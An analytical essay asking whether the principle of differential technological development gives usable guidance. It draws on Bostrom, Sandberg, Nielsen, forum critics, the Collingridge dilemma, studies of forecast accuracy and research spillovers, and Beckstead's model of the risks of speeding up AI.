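# Does differential technological development give usable practical guidance?

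## The principle and the charge that it says too little

Differential technological development is a proposal to change the relative timing of technologies so that those that reduce risk come before those that increase it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in 2002, though the practice may be far older. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, points to the followers of Mo Zi in China's Warring States era, who spread methods of defending cities, hoping to make aggressive war impractical.

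Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, described the principle as an attempt to “retard the implementation of dangerous technologies” and to speed up the implementation of beneficial ones, especially any that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In 2019 he restated it as “Retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies”, especially those that raise existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects), and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that lower existential risks from nature or from other technologies. The introductory forum post *Differential technological development* opens with this version. The change from “implementation” to “development” matters because a government can hold back the implementation of a technology that laboratories have already developed, but to hold back development it has to intervene in research.

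A risky technology here is one whose arrival raises the chance or size of a catastrophe, whatever its benefits. A protective technology lowers the risk from another technology. Sandberg distinguishes three ways it can do this: by making the other technology safer, as carbon capture does for a fossil fuel power plant; by defending against it, as a vaccine does; or by replacing it, as low-emission energy sources do.

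Bostrom, for example, wanted research on vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostics to run ahead of biological weapons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that small groups will be able to build a pandemic virus in 2040 and that a vaccine effective against any such virus will come in 2045. The lead time, meaning how long before the danger the protection arrives, is then minus five years. If each unprotected year carries a 1% chance of a release, the chance of a release during the gap is about 4.9%. A funder who brings the vaccine forward by three years cuts that to about 2%, even though both technologies still arrive.

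Because the principle concerns the order in which technologies arrive, it can hold even if people eventually build everything they can. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which *Differential technological development* quotes at length, Bostrom considers a policymaker who wants to cut funding for a dangerous field. Scientists object that the cut is futile because someone somewhere will develop whatever is feasible. Bostrom calls the general form of this idea the technological completion conjecture: unless research effectively stops, humanity will obtain every important capability that some possible technology offers. He answers that even if the conjecture is true, funding can affect when a technology appears, who builds it and in what circumstances. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and if they had come first, the New World might have escaped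 its great epidemics. His example is good evidence that the order of inventions can vary, but it is no evidence that anyone alive at the time could have chosen a better order.

Bostrom focused on the timing of technologies because he thought it probably impossible to prevent a feasible one with large commercial potential. Imperfect regulation may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal with destructive nanobots that copy themselves in the wild. He thought we have some power over the rate of development and perhaps over the order in which technologies arrive, though he added in a parenthesis that the extent of this power “depends on how we define ‘we’”. Much of the later argument about the principle's practical worth is about who has this power and how much.

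### Four conditions of guidance

An order in which technologies arrive can be desirable without helping anyone decide what to do. The principle guides an actor only if four conditions hold. First, the actor can tell in time whether an action raises or lowers total risk, even if not by how much. Second, the actor's choice changes when a technology arrives. Third, the advice goes beyond what ordinary reasons already recommend. Fourth, the advice identifies a specific action.

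A foundation might be able to afford only one of two grants. The first would pay for sensors that detect unfamiliar viruses in city sewage, and the second for a cheap benchtop DNA printer that biologists of every kind would like to have.

The sensors probably lower risk. The machine is harder to judge, since it would save time both for people who design vaccines and for anyone trying to assemble a dangerous virus. The foundation has to decide which effect is larger before funding the machine, when nobody has yet used one. Leverage depends on what others are doing. If three companies are already racing to sell such a machine, the foundation's refusal might delay it by only a few weeks. The foundation's replaceability is then high, meaning that others would soon do the same work if it did not. Sewage sensors have few private buyers, so the same money might make them available years sooner.

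The third condition can fail even when the first two hold. Sensors also help against seasonal influenza, and if the foundation's usual health calculations already rank them first, the principle hasn't changed this decision. It makes a difference only if those calculations favoured the DNA machine, for its value to the whole of biology, and the foundation now reverses the ranking. To meet the fourth condition, a resolution to favour protective technology must become something a programme officer can carry out, such as funding the sensors this year or backing the machine only if its makers build in a check on what customers print.

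All four conditions have to hold at once, which makes the principle easier to criticize. If each held in 60% of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in about 13%. The conditions are probably positively correlated, which would make the true share higher. For example, a foundation that understands a field well enough to judge the sign is also more likely to spot a specific action. Even so, moderate doubts about each condition can add up to severe doubt about the whole.

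### The emptiness charge

The emptiness charge is the argument that the principle fails these conditions so often that it gives almost no advice. In steps, it runs:

1. Nobody can foresee the effects of a line of research early enough to tell whether it will raise or lower total risk.
2. A single funder, scientist or government hardly moves the date at which a technology arrives.
3. Deliberate attempts to slow a technology rarely succeed.
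4. What remains is the advice to accelerate good technologies, and nobody needs a principle for that.

The first three premises are empirical. The record of past technologies can support or undermine them, and the results may well differ between fields. Premise 1 draws on the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people can steer a technology most easily while they know least about what it will do. Premise 2 depends on replaceability. Proponents themselves concede much of premise 3. Sandberg reviews a long list of attempted prohibitions, finds that none was completely effective, and therefore thinks that speeding up protective technologies deserves more investigation.

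Premise 4 is a conceptual claim that depends on what one takes the advice to be, so counting cases cannot settle it. In both wordings, Bostrom calls for faster progress in beneficial technologies, “especially” protective ones. On the general part alone, a funder of cancer drugs should carry on. But the “especially” implies a ranking, which can put a vaccine against a virus that does not exist yet above a drug for an illness that does. Many funders would not have ranked them that way. Critics can answer that an ordinary concern about disasters yields the same ranking without any principle about timing.

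In their strongest form, the premises undercut one another. If nobody could ever tell whether research would do good or harm, nobody would know which technologies are the good ones, and nothing obvious would remain, contrary to premise 4. If no actor could change when a technology arrives, funding vaccines would be as futile as boycotting weapons research. Bostrom observes, in a footnote that *Differential technological development* reproduces, that scientists who call funding cuts futile almost never say the same about funding increases, though the argument seems to apply equally to both. The charge therefore works best as the claim that actors seldom know enough, and seldom have enough influence, for the principle to change what they do.

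### Who has voiced it

Several of these doubts appear together in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about how to do the most good with limited resources. In *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA*, Max_Daniel (2021) compared longtermists with people in progress studies. Longtermists give great weight to the distant future and worry most about catastrophes from new technology. People in progress studies fear that science and economic growth are slowing down, and want to learn how to keep them going. Daniel, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presented differential progress as the longtermists' aim.

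Peter Hartree, who described himself as more familiar with effective altruism than with progress studies, replied on 3 June that the idea “seems right in theory” but that the project of applying it seemed “nascent”. He wrote that people's stories about which areas to speed up and which to slow down are speculative, and he saw limited prospects of making them very robust. Anyone who adopts the principle still has to “take a punt” on matters with extremely high stakes. He also could not think of public discussions of how strong a version of the principle to aim for. This is a separate problem, because even someone who knew whether each project was helpful or harmful would not know how much ordinary benefit to give up to have technologies arrive in a better order.

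A commenter using the name AppliedDivinityStudies, who had written at length about how progress studies treats existential risk, answered in October that the particulars mattered a lot. For instance, it is hard to argue that a cost-effective malaria vaccine will bring about superintelligence within a couple of decades, though the worry about growth gets somewhat stronger over a century. The commenter added briefly that the principle depends on global coordination far more than people concerned with existential risk tend to think.

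Jason Crawford, writing as someone "fairly steeped in Progress Studies" and contributing to it, was sympathetic to the principle but had no clear idea what programme of action or next steps it would involve in practice. He admitted that he had not engaged deeply with the literature. The post he was replying to did give some examples, including making machine learning systems transparent enough to reveal whether they are deceiving their users, and improving norms for publishing biological research that could help attackers as well as doctors. These only partly answer his complaint, because they are areas of work and he was asking for steps.

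Hartree doubts that anyone can apply the principle robustly, AppliedDivinityStudies doubts that actors can use it without coordinating, and Crawford cannot see what he should do to follow it. None of them says that the principle is empty, and all three were writing quick forum comments. The four-premise charge of emptiness combines several people's doubts into a stronger claim than any in the thread.

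In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute raises a problem that comes before prediction, which is whether the category is defined well enough to be useful at all. People tend to shorten the principle to a preference for defensive over offensive technologies, and he gives five examples that are hard to sort this way. The ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons is meant to deter attacks, but it could also devastate another country. Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield looks purely defensive, but many analysts argued that it would make an American first strike more likely by weakening the retaliation. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep pace with advanced AI, or let companies and governments influence their users' minds. Geoengineering might relieve climate change or disrupt the Indian monsoon.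 Even a vaccine becomes a weapon of sorts if its owners deny it to an enemy, though Nielsen still tends to count vaccines as clearly protective.

The pattern of disagreement troubles Nielsen most. Well-informed people often tell him that a case is obvious, but they disagree about which answer is the obvious one. Opinion also shifts over time. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds, among the technologies worth having early, because it could shorten the dangerous interval between nanotechnological weapons and the defences against them. Nielsen suspects that few people would now classify work on superintelligence that way, and he wonders how far people's views of what is protective depend on the fears of the day.

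Part of this difficulty goes away if one defines a protective technology by its effect on risk, not its function. Whether a missile shield would have made nuclear war more or less likely is then a well-formed question, but still a very hard one, so Nielsen's examples end up supporting premise 1. He grants that the classification is often reasonably clear for existing technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft. The difficulty is with long-run effects, which the principle was meant to help with. He is tempted to abandon long-range foresight and deal with problems as they become imminent, but he does not go that far. His partial conclusions are that he should look for a better category, and that people who use this one should keep re-evaluating their classifications and seek independent judgments from varied sources. He insists on this because funders increasingly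 make decisions in the principle's name.

### The published reply

The main academic defence came twenty years after Bostrom's paper. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) starts from climate change, where cleaner energy sources show how the relative timing of technologies can limit a harm, and proposes the same approach for fields such as synthetic biology and AI. In their announcement, *differential technology development preprint on the concept*, Sandbrink and colleagues wrote that the paper was, to their knowledge, the first academic article to attempt a comprehensive statement of the principle. They said one aim was to explore where people could viably implement it.

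They address the first two conditions of guidance directly. They write that, to be of practical use, the approach requires being able to anticipate or identify the impacts of technologies and to intervene in their relative timing. They find that “both are sometimes viable”. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al, 2024), the renamed, peer-reviewed version, keeps both requirements and the qualifier “sometimes”.

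This claim is even more modest than it first looks. The words "or identify" include cases where the danger is already visible, as it was with carbon emissions, so the claim does not require foresight about technologies that nobody has built. It also does not imply that the two abilities occur in the same case. If the Collingridge dilemma is right, they may tend to exclude each other, because influence is available early but knowledge comes late.

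Sandbrink and colleagues also expect less of the principle than its critics do. They present it as “one lens” for generating options, which governments, philanthropists or companies would then weigh against their other concerns, and they say it does not replace broader governance of innovation. A lens can be useful if it occasionally leads someone to a grant or a rule that nobody had considered. Someone who wants to know what to do next will expect more, and the word “sometimes” gives them little guidance. If the two abilities coincided in one case out of twenty, Sandbrink and colleagues would be correct, but a critic could also correctly say that the principle almost never helps.

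## Whether the effects of research can be known in time

Premise 1 of the emptiness charge depends on the words "early enough". We can see today what car exhaust does to city air, but a funder who wants to change the order in which technologies arrive has to judge a line of research while it is still in the laboratory.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The British historian of science David Collingridge described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Edward Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* retells the argument as a sequence of events. At first, a technology is still changing, and its effects depend on what engineers build with it, how many people use the products, and how habits and institutions adjust. Regulators do not yet know the harms well enough to write a sensible rule. As the technology spreads, experience reveals both the harms and the controls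 that would limit them. By then, companies and users have come to depend on the technology and resist those controls.

Collingridge drew mainly on nuclear power, air and water pollution, and the history of the car. Cars fit the sequence well, since manufacturers put millions of polluting ones on the road before anyone began reducing their emissions.

The dilemma is harsher for differential technological development in one way, because someone who wants to reorder inventions has to act before the invention exists, whereas regulators of exhaust fumes could wait until there were fumes to measure. It is milder in another way, because the late resistance mostly hinders people who want to restrain the harmful technology. A laboratory can develop a cleaner engine even if carmakers object, although getting it into cars may still take a law. Learning late is therefore tolerable when harm builds up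 slowly and protection can catch up, but it is no use when the first serious accident is catastrophic.

### Which risks people have managed well

Taken literally, the dilemma implies that nobody can ever control a technological risk. Parson, who teaches environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks this is plainly false, because the United States and other industrial democracies have reduced many kinds of pollution and controlled many new hazards. He instead treats knowledge and control as separate conditions that each vary from case to case, so a society with poor knowledge may still manage a risk if its means of control are good. He describes three classes of risk that people have managed well and three that they have found hard to manage, and he warns that the classes overlap and do not cover every risk.

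Most of the successes involve new technologies that do harm in familiar ways. Engineers can work out how much fuel a new engine burns, what comes out of the exhaust and where it goes. In Parson's words, “Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table”. Advocates of regulation often lose the first time or two. But as the number of cars or factories grows, they can more easily show that the harm is worth controlling, and as engineers improve the controls, that industry can afford them. Parson judges that cleaner technology roughly keeps pace with growing activity, or perhaps does slightly better. He counts that as success only where the environment can tolerate the harm and does not collapse suddenly in the meantime.

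People have also done well with complicated systems that seldom fail but could fail terribly, such as nuclear power stations and airliners. Analysts understand the risks poorly, because they cannot calculate every path to an accident and serious accidents are too rare to teach them much. Strong control makes up for this. Engineers build several layers of safety, a limited number of competent organisations run the equipment, and people fear an accident so much that hardly anybody opposes strict safety in principle. Parson cites projections of zero radiation deaths from Three Mile Island, the one large failure of a commercial reactor in the United States, and about 4,000 eventual cancer deaths from Chernobyl, though estimates for Chernobyl vary widely. He compares this with an estimated 13,200 deaths from American coal-fired power in 2010 alone. He also concedes that a few decades may be too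 short to judge a system whose main danger is a rare disaster.

The third group of successes consists of scientific experiments that might themselves have caused a catastrophe. Parson's examples are the first work on recombinant DNA in the early 1970s, experiments to make lethal influenza viruses spread between mammals, and particle colliders that a few experts feared might destroy the Earth. These risks were the least understood, since experts could not agree whether they were real at all. But the research was also the easiest to control, because public agencies fund much of it, can attach conditions or suspend it, and deal with a small, closely connected community. Biologists paused the recombinant DNA work, tightened laboratory safety and went ahead, and nothing terrible happened. Parson admits that they may simply have been lucky. If they understood the risks too poorly, the risk assessment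 was only a formality and they went ahead without knowing whether it was safe.

Some hard cases involve materials that do harm in a way scientists discover only after industries are using them on a large scale. This happened with smog from car exhaust, acid rain, and the damage to the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Researchers had honest doubts about the new claims, companies with something to lose raised more doubts, and governments sometimes needed new legal powers before they could respond.

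Other risks can't be predicted from the technology alone, because they depend on how millions of people and many governments later react to it. Parson's examples include smartphones that distract drivers, and cheap ways of cooling the climate that might weaken the will to cut emissions. To limit such risks, regulators have to control how people use the technology instead of the technology itself, which means monitoring far more people and interfering more often with personal liberty.

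Finally, Parson considers loosely defined fields that share a name, including synthetic biology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. Each name covers activities with very different risks, so rules based on the name can restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work. Researchers can also evade such rules, as they did with clumsy attempts to ban cloning. Bostrom and his successors proposed the principle largely with these three fields in mind, so they were applying it to the class of technologies for which Parson finds both knowledge and control especially weak.

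### A solvent, a virus and an AI model

Suppose a company invents a solvent for cleaning circuit boards. Chemists can measure its flammability, its toxicity and how long it lasts in air and water, and compare it with the solvent that factories use now. If it does harm through one of these known mechanisms, a funder can tell before it ships whether its effect will be good or bad. These tests can miss a mechanism that nobody knows about. People thought CFCs were benign until Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out in the 1970s that their chlorine could destroy ozone in the stratosphere. Chemists now know to check for that as well. Each such discovery adds a mechanism to the list, so foresight about chemicals ought to improve over time.

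Experiments that make influenza viruses more transmissible, the best-known kind of gain-of-function research, belong with Parson's dangerous experiments. Parson was writing while a US moratorium on funding such work was in force, which illustrates how much control public funders have. Funders are much less certain whether the research does more good than harm. The risk of a virus escaping is obvious, but supporters expect the research to help the world prepare for natural pandemics. Parson's class also does not fully capture the danger, because he is concerned with the experiment itself going wrong. Once researchers publish their methods, the danger also depends on who reads them and what those readers want, and the case starts to resemble the ones that depend on human reactions.

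A general-purpose AI model is hard to describe in a way that helps predict its effects. The same model might correct a student's code, write a fraudster's emails and help a biologist design a protein. Its developers can test what it is able to do, but its total effect on risk depends on who uses it and how everyone else adapts. “AI research” covers so many different things that asking whether it raises or lowers risk is unlikely to produce a useful answer. Narrower questions are easier to answer, such as whether software that checks DNA orders for dangerous sequences will make it harder to buy the parts of a virus. How well people can foresee the effects of research therefore depends partly on how specifically they describe it, though others may still find uses that its funder never considered.

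### Failing to foresee and failing to act

In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. According to Sandberg, officials told Ufimtsev that the work had no significant military or economic value, and military censors saw no reason to block its open publication. American engineers translated his book and used it in the stealth bomber project. The censors had missed one of the most important military uses of the period, even though spotting such uses was part of their job.

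Ufimtsev's case is strong evidence that experts can overlook a use of research, but weaker evidence about whether they can tell if a use will help or harm. A censor who had foreseen an aircraft that radar could hardly detect would still have had to decide whether it made nuclear war more or less likely, which is as hard as the question Nielsen raises about missile shields. The case is also somewhat encouraging, because the people who wanted to build such an aircraft saw that they could use his work. Parson recommends that risk assessors ask how people might want to use a new capability, and a bomber designer would probably have answered that question better than a censor.

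When X-rays were new, there was a moral panic about men seeing through women's clothing in the street, and the public gave little thought to burns or cancer. A funder who followed public concern would have paid for protecting privacy before protecting people from radiation. Inventors are not reliable guides either. When the British writer Havelock Ellis asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, Maxim, who had a commercial interest in the gun, replied, “No, it will make war impossible”.

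Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned at the start of the antibiotic age that bacteria would become resistant. He was right, but doctors went on overprescribing antibiotics for many years. The knowledge was available and people failed to act on it, so this is a poor argument against foresight. Climate change is similar. Parson notes that scientists had known the basic mechanism for more than a century, and had confirmed its potential importance two to three decades before climate change reached the policy agenda.

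Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, distinguishes unintended effects from unexpected ones. A doctor who prescribes a painkiller that causes drowsiness doesn't intend the drowsiness but expects it, and so tells the patient not to drive. Andrews also explains why institutions often wait for harm before acting. American courts usually want evidence of harm before they grant relief, and an issue has to attract headlines and organised advocates before legislators take it up. He sees some sense in waiting, since a government that reacts to evidence is less likely to waste money on insignificant dangers.

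Money can also bias how people read uncertain evidence. Parson describes an argument by the ecologists Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that when it is uncertain how many fish a fleet can safely catch, political pressure favours the optimistic estimate, and overfishing follows despite laws meant to prevent it.

Failing to act on a correct prediction damages the principle much less than failing to predict at all. A foundation that believed Fleming in the 1940s could have paid for research on new antibiotics, or on quick tests to show which patients needed one, without persuading any doctor to prescribe less. Fleming's case therefore illustrates how hard it is to slow things down, and it counts slightly against premise 1. The X-ray panic and the censors' mistake do support the premise, but people remember them because they are embarrassing. A fair test has to start with a set of predictions and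 count how many came true.

### How often forecasts come true

In the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed, a number of authors predicted what military technology would appear by 2020. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, scored these predictions, which ranged from guns and missiles to unmanned systems and electronic warfare. They judged the overall accuracy to be quite high by several measures. In a later summary, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), they put it at 76% or better, depending on how one defines an accurate forecast. Kott and Perconti also found that accuracy for technologies that gather and process information differed strongly from accuracy for other kinds.

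That is a much better record than the anecdotes suggest. Kott was chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory and Perconti its director, and they recommend long-term forecasts as a tool for managing military research, so they have some stake in a good result, though I would not make too much of this. A larger worry is that the predictions may have been easy. In the magazine War on the Rocks, Kott explains that a major weapons programme now commonly takes around two decades from concept to first operational use, after ten or more years of basic science. Much of what armies would have in 2020 must therefore have been under development, or at least discussion, when the forecasts were made, so predicting it was partly a matter of knowing what was already planned.

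Studies of past forecasts are also limited because they can assess only precise claims. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a separate study that sorted old forecasts by method, time horizon, maturity of the technology and other attributes. To qualify, a forecast had to name a technology, an event and a time frame, and be specific enough to check later. "Robotics will become more important" would be useless because almost any outcome could confirm it. Many early worries about a technology are equally vague, so such studies would leave them out and measure the accuracy only of people who already knew enough to be specific.

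Kott and Perconti scored whether technologies appeared, not what effects they had. Someone who predicted armed drones by 2020 would get a point whether the drones made war more likely or less. Arrival dates still matter to the principle, because a lead time is the gap between two of them. If each forecast has a 76% chance of being right, independently of the other, both are right about 58% of the time, though the predicted order can still be correct when the dates are somewhat wrong. But a good record of predicting arrivals doesn't show that people can predict whether a technology's effects will be good or bad, which is what premise 1 is about.

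### Where funded research ends up

Economists have worked forward from grants to the inventions that build on them. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) did this for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), using patents by drug and biotechnology companies from 1980 to 2012. They divided the research into 14,085 areas, each a combination of disease, scientific approach and year. They then linked grants to the scientific articles those grants had supported, and linked those articles, or closely related ones, to the patents that cited them, whatever disease the patents concerned.

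The NIH may give more money to areas that are about to produce patents anyway, so simply comparing areas by their funding would mislead. Azoulay and colleagues therefore used the way each NIH institute funds applications, which is in order of rank until its budget runs out. Applications just above and just below the cut-off are about equally good, so an area that happens to have more of them above it gets extra money by chance. Comparing areas that got more and less of this extra money, they estimated that an additional $10 million led to 2.7 more private-sector patents, though with a wide margin of error.

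Many of these patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. The windfall estimates give 1.4 additional patents for the intended disease and 2.2 for other diseases. (The researchers estimated these separately, so they do not add up to 2.7.) A method that uses all changes in funding, not just the windfalls, gives 2.7 for the intended disease and 2.3 for others. Azoulay and colleagues summarise this as half of the patents going to other diseases. They give the example of the National Cancer Institute funding a study of cell division in frog embryos, which might also help people who work on tissue regeneration.

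The indirect influence of research is easy to miss. Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017) found that patents directly acknowledged only 8.4% of 365,380 NIH grants, while 31% of the grants had produced research that private-sector patents cited.

Most NIH money goes to basic research, so perhaps results would stay closer to the intended field if the funder asked for a particular invention. The US Department of Energy does this in a programme for small firms, which offers grants of $150,000 to $1 million for work on topics that the department chooses. To study the results, Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, compared the wording of each topic with the wording of patents in about 10,000 technical categories, and graded the categories by how closely they matched. Some states add a bonus worth 25% to 100% of the federal award, which gave the study variation in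 funding that had little to do with a technology's promise.

Myers and Lanahan estimate that for every patent by a firm that received a grant, others produced three more. According to Myers's lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2023), about 37% of these additional patents closely matched the topic that the funding department had asked for, 40% matched moderately and 23% matched poorly. The share "outside the field" is therefore 23% or 63%, depending on whether moderate matches count as outside it. Foreign firms and inventors accounted for 40% of the total. Myers also calculates that a funder who followed only citations would miss about half of the spillovers, even in hindsight.

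One recipient, Subsurface Insights, got its first funding to monitor contaminated ground and now supplies companies that store heat in aquifers. Dyevre (2024) mentions another example, vertical farms that build on NASA's research into growing plants in space, but adds that many people regard such examples as cherry-picked. Myers and Lanahan's estimates address this concern well because they come from patents across all fields of technology rather than a list of successes.

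The studies show that a grant's stated purpose is a weak guide to its eventual uses, even when the funder has specified the invention it wants. Reading a project's title is therefore not enough to know whether its effects will be good or bad. None of this is evidence of harm, since a patent for a different disease is usually good news, and heat storage probably is too.

Whether unexpected uses make it hard to tell if research raises or lowers risk depends more on the size of their effects than on their number. Suppose, with invented figures, that a grant lowers risk by 10 units in its own field. Its effects elsewhere follow a bell curve centred on zero, so they are as likely to raise risk as to lower it. If these other effects have a standard deviation of 3 units, the grant raises total risk less than once in a thousand cases. If the standard deviation is 30 units, it raises total risk 37%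 of the time, and the funder can predict the direction of the total effect only a little better than chance.

I suspect that most medical research has only tiny stray effects on catastrophic risk, but Ufimtsev's work is a reminder that a few stray effects are larger. Patent data can't show how common these are, because governments keep some military inventions secret and terrorists do not file patents. Spillovers more certainly dilute a grant's intended benefit. If half of what a vaccine grant produces ends up in other areas of medicine, the funder has bought less protection than it planned, but probably still some.

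### When anticipation works

Sandberg grants that people often cannot tell whether a proposed technology will do good or harm, and that their attempts are frequently unreliable, but he thinks they sometimes can. For example, solar power is fairly obviously good on balance, and a new poison that lasts for decades in the environment is fairly obviously bad. He thinks useful predictions are easier to make when the risk comes from a defining feature of the technology, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly or under control.

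Nuclear weapons had such a defining feature. Physicists could tell long before anyone built a bomb that it would be far more destructive than ordinary explosives, because nuclear reactions release much more energy than chemical ones. When a technology improves in small steps, people can extend the trend to predict its effects. Sandberg predicts from the falling cost of reading DNA that keeping one's genome private will become nearly impossible, and from the growing abilities of language models that new kinds of scams and disinformation will appear. He gives the car as an example of a technology that spread slowly enough for engineers to observe its effects and add seat belts, crumple zones and airbags.

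Slow spread helps least with the technologies that Bostrom had in mind. Car designers learned from fatal crashes, but if the first accident with an engineered virus could start a pandemic, its effects may be observed too late to prevent one. Technologies may also spread quickly. Parson mentions gene-editing kits that were already on sale for about $200, and software can spread even faster.

Steady improvement is more useful for prediction, though mainly for predicting dates and quantities. Someone might use the falling price of DNA synthesis to estimate when a small group will be able to afford the parts of a virus. But as with the benchtop DNA printer, the trend does not show whether attackers or vaccine developers gain more. In AI, extrapolation probably works for scams, because they already exist and AI adds to them. It works less well for the risky behaviour that Sandberg says people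 fear will emerge in very powerful systems, since weaker systems may show no sign of it.

The effects of a technology can be foreseen earliest when they follow from its defining features. Bostrom could describe the danger of self-replicating nanobots before anyone had built one. Quantum computers are perhaps the clearest case. A fully developed one would break nearly all current encryption. Cryptographers already know this, so the US National Security Agency, Google and others are working on replacements it could not break.

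But a defining feature reveals a hazard, and judging whether a technology does more good than harm also requires knowing what it protects against. Sandberg's discussion of AI illustrates the difficulty. He thinks disaster is likely if powerful AI arrives before a method of making it safe. He also reports an argument, close to one Bostrom made in 2002, that a safe superintelligence could protect humanity from nearly every other global risk, so a long delay is also dangerous. He does not claim to know whether that argument is correct. Elsewhere in the chapter, he says the principle is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are unpredictable and often mixed. This is a large concession because it appears to cover AI and many of the basic tools of biology.

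Sandberg points out that people often disagree about whether a technology is good or bad, but disagree less about what would make it safer. Someone who has no idea whether cheap DNA synthesis is good on balance can still see the value of screening orders for dangerous sequences. The funder of a protective technology needs to know only that the hazard is real and that the protection works, and doesn't have to forecast everything the risky technology will do.

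Even this smaller amount of knowledge takes some checking. Andrews cites a computerised system for doctors' orders that was supposed to reduce medical errors. Patient deaths rose significantly after its introduction because it did not perform as expected in real-world conditions. Sandberg recommends protective technologies that act directly on the problem and whose success people can assess by criteria that few dispute. A sensor that detects a virus in sewage meets both conditions, while a superintelligence that is supposed to protect everyone from all threats meets neither. The sensor's makers can also try it in one city before selling it more widely.

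Premise 1 is therefore false as a general claim about research. It is weakest for protective technologies with direct effects, where people can often know enough years ahead, as cryptographers do with quantum computers. It is strongest for general-purpose technologies, where I think critics are mostly right that no one can tell from the research itself whether its effects will be good or bad. Parson expects such hard cases to become more common as biology and AI open up more uses. People can therefore often foresee enough to choose a protective project, but seldom enough to justify holding back a whole field.

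Cases such as gain-of-function research and the benchtop DNA printer fall between these. Their dangers and benefits are both visible in advance, so better prediction of new uses would help only a little. The funder mainly needs an estimate of how large each effect is, which people who build quantitative models of total risk try to provide.

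## Whether speeding up a field raises or lowers total risk

At Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, Nick Beckstead tried in 2015 to work out whether speeding up AI would do more good than harm, and Matt Clancy did the same for science as a whole in 2024.

### Beckstead's model of earlier AI

Beckstead's post on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell has the same title as the forum introduction to the principle, *Differential technological development*. He took his inputs from a survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk. The median participant gave a 19% probability of human extinction by 2100, including 5 percentage points from AI. The participants probably worried about such risks more than most people, and Beckstead had little confidence in their guesses. The figures illustrate how the calculation works and are not estimates of the risk today.

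Beckstead spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, or about 0.16 points a year. He also assumed that safe advanced AI would make the other risks negligible once it arrived. If AI comes a year earlier, the world therefore avoids about 0.16 points of other risk.

If AI arrives a year earlier, there is one year less to prepare. Suppose N more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI, from 5 points to 2.5. Losing one of those years then adds 2.5/N points of risk on average. The benefit of a one-year speed-up is 14/85 points, or about 0.16, so the two effects are equal when N is about 15. In Beckstead's own example N is 20, so the lost year adds 0.125 points and speeding up AI slightly reduces the chance of extinction. If N is 10, the lost year adds 0.25 points and the same speed-up makes extinction more likely. Nobody has measured N, and a reasonable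 person could put it above or below 15.

The result also depends on how research reduces the risk over time. Beckstead averaged the halving over the 20 years. Suppose instead that each year of research removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, and that the risk is 5% if AI arrives on its expected date. Arriving a year early then raises the AI risk to about 5.18%. This increase of 0.18 percentage points is larger than the 0.16 saved, so the advice reverses even though N is still 20.

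A larger uncertainty is how dangerous AI is compared with everything else. If R is the ratio of AI risk to all other risks, the break-even in Beckstead's averaged version is N = 42.5 × R. The survey's ratio of 5/14 gives the 15 years above. Someone who thinks AI is as dangerous as all other risks combined should favour a speed-up only if halving the AI risk would take more than about 42 years. Brian Tomasik, commenting under the post, put the ratio close to 10 and concluded that the model still counted against speeding up AI. At that ratio the break-even is about 425 years, so his conclusion holds for almost any plausible N.

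*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on advanced AI and economic growth, also puts the danger from AI several orders of magnitude above the risk AI might remove. But its supporting calculation counts only natural extinction risks, under which humanity could expect to survive for at least a few hundred thousand years. Beckstead's 14 points cover all extinction risks other than AI, including weapons that people might build, so the ratio relevant to his model could be much lower. The paper also leaves open whether AI would lower or raise these background risks.

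Beckstead himself listed eight limitations, and perhaps the most serious is that risks from future technology will not be spread evenly over the century. If factories that assemble products atom by atom would arrive in 2060 and advanced AI in 2050, getting AI sooner does not reduce the danger from those factories. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 14 points fall between 2060 and 2100. If AI would otherwise arrive in 2050, speeding it up by a year avoids no other risk and can only do harm. If AI would otherwise arrive in 2080, the same speed-up avoids 0.35 points, and it lowers total risk whenever N is above about 7.

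AI might also leave some of the other risks in place. Beckstead thought it might greatly reduce the danger from biological weapons, but countries could still use nuclear ones. The survey's 5% presumably included some assumption about when AI would arrive and how well people would have prepared. He left out catastrophes short of extinction, who would build advanced AI first, and whether international relations would be calm enough for them to prioritize safety. He concluded that the net effect of faster progress was unclear.

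### Bostrom's case for early superintelligence

Bostrom had been much more confident in 2002, when he wanted superintelligence to come before nanotechnology. He thought superintelligence could help protect against nanotechnological weapons, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. He acknowledged that superintelligence had dangers of its own, but thought humanity would have to face these “at some point no matter what”.

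In Beckstead's terms, that last step treats the danger from AI as fixed. If waiting does nothing to reduce it, N is infinite and losing a year of preparation does not increase the risk. Someone who expects safety research to make a large difference can accept Bostrom's principle, and even his argument about order, and still want superintelligence later. Bostrom himself soon made the case for waiting in a 2003 paper, which showed that even very long delays could in theory be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk.

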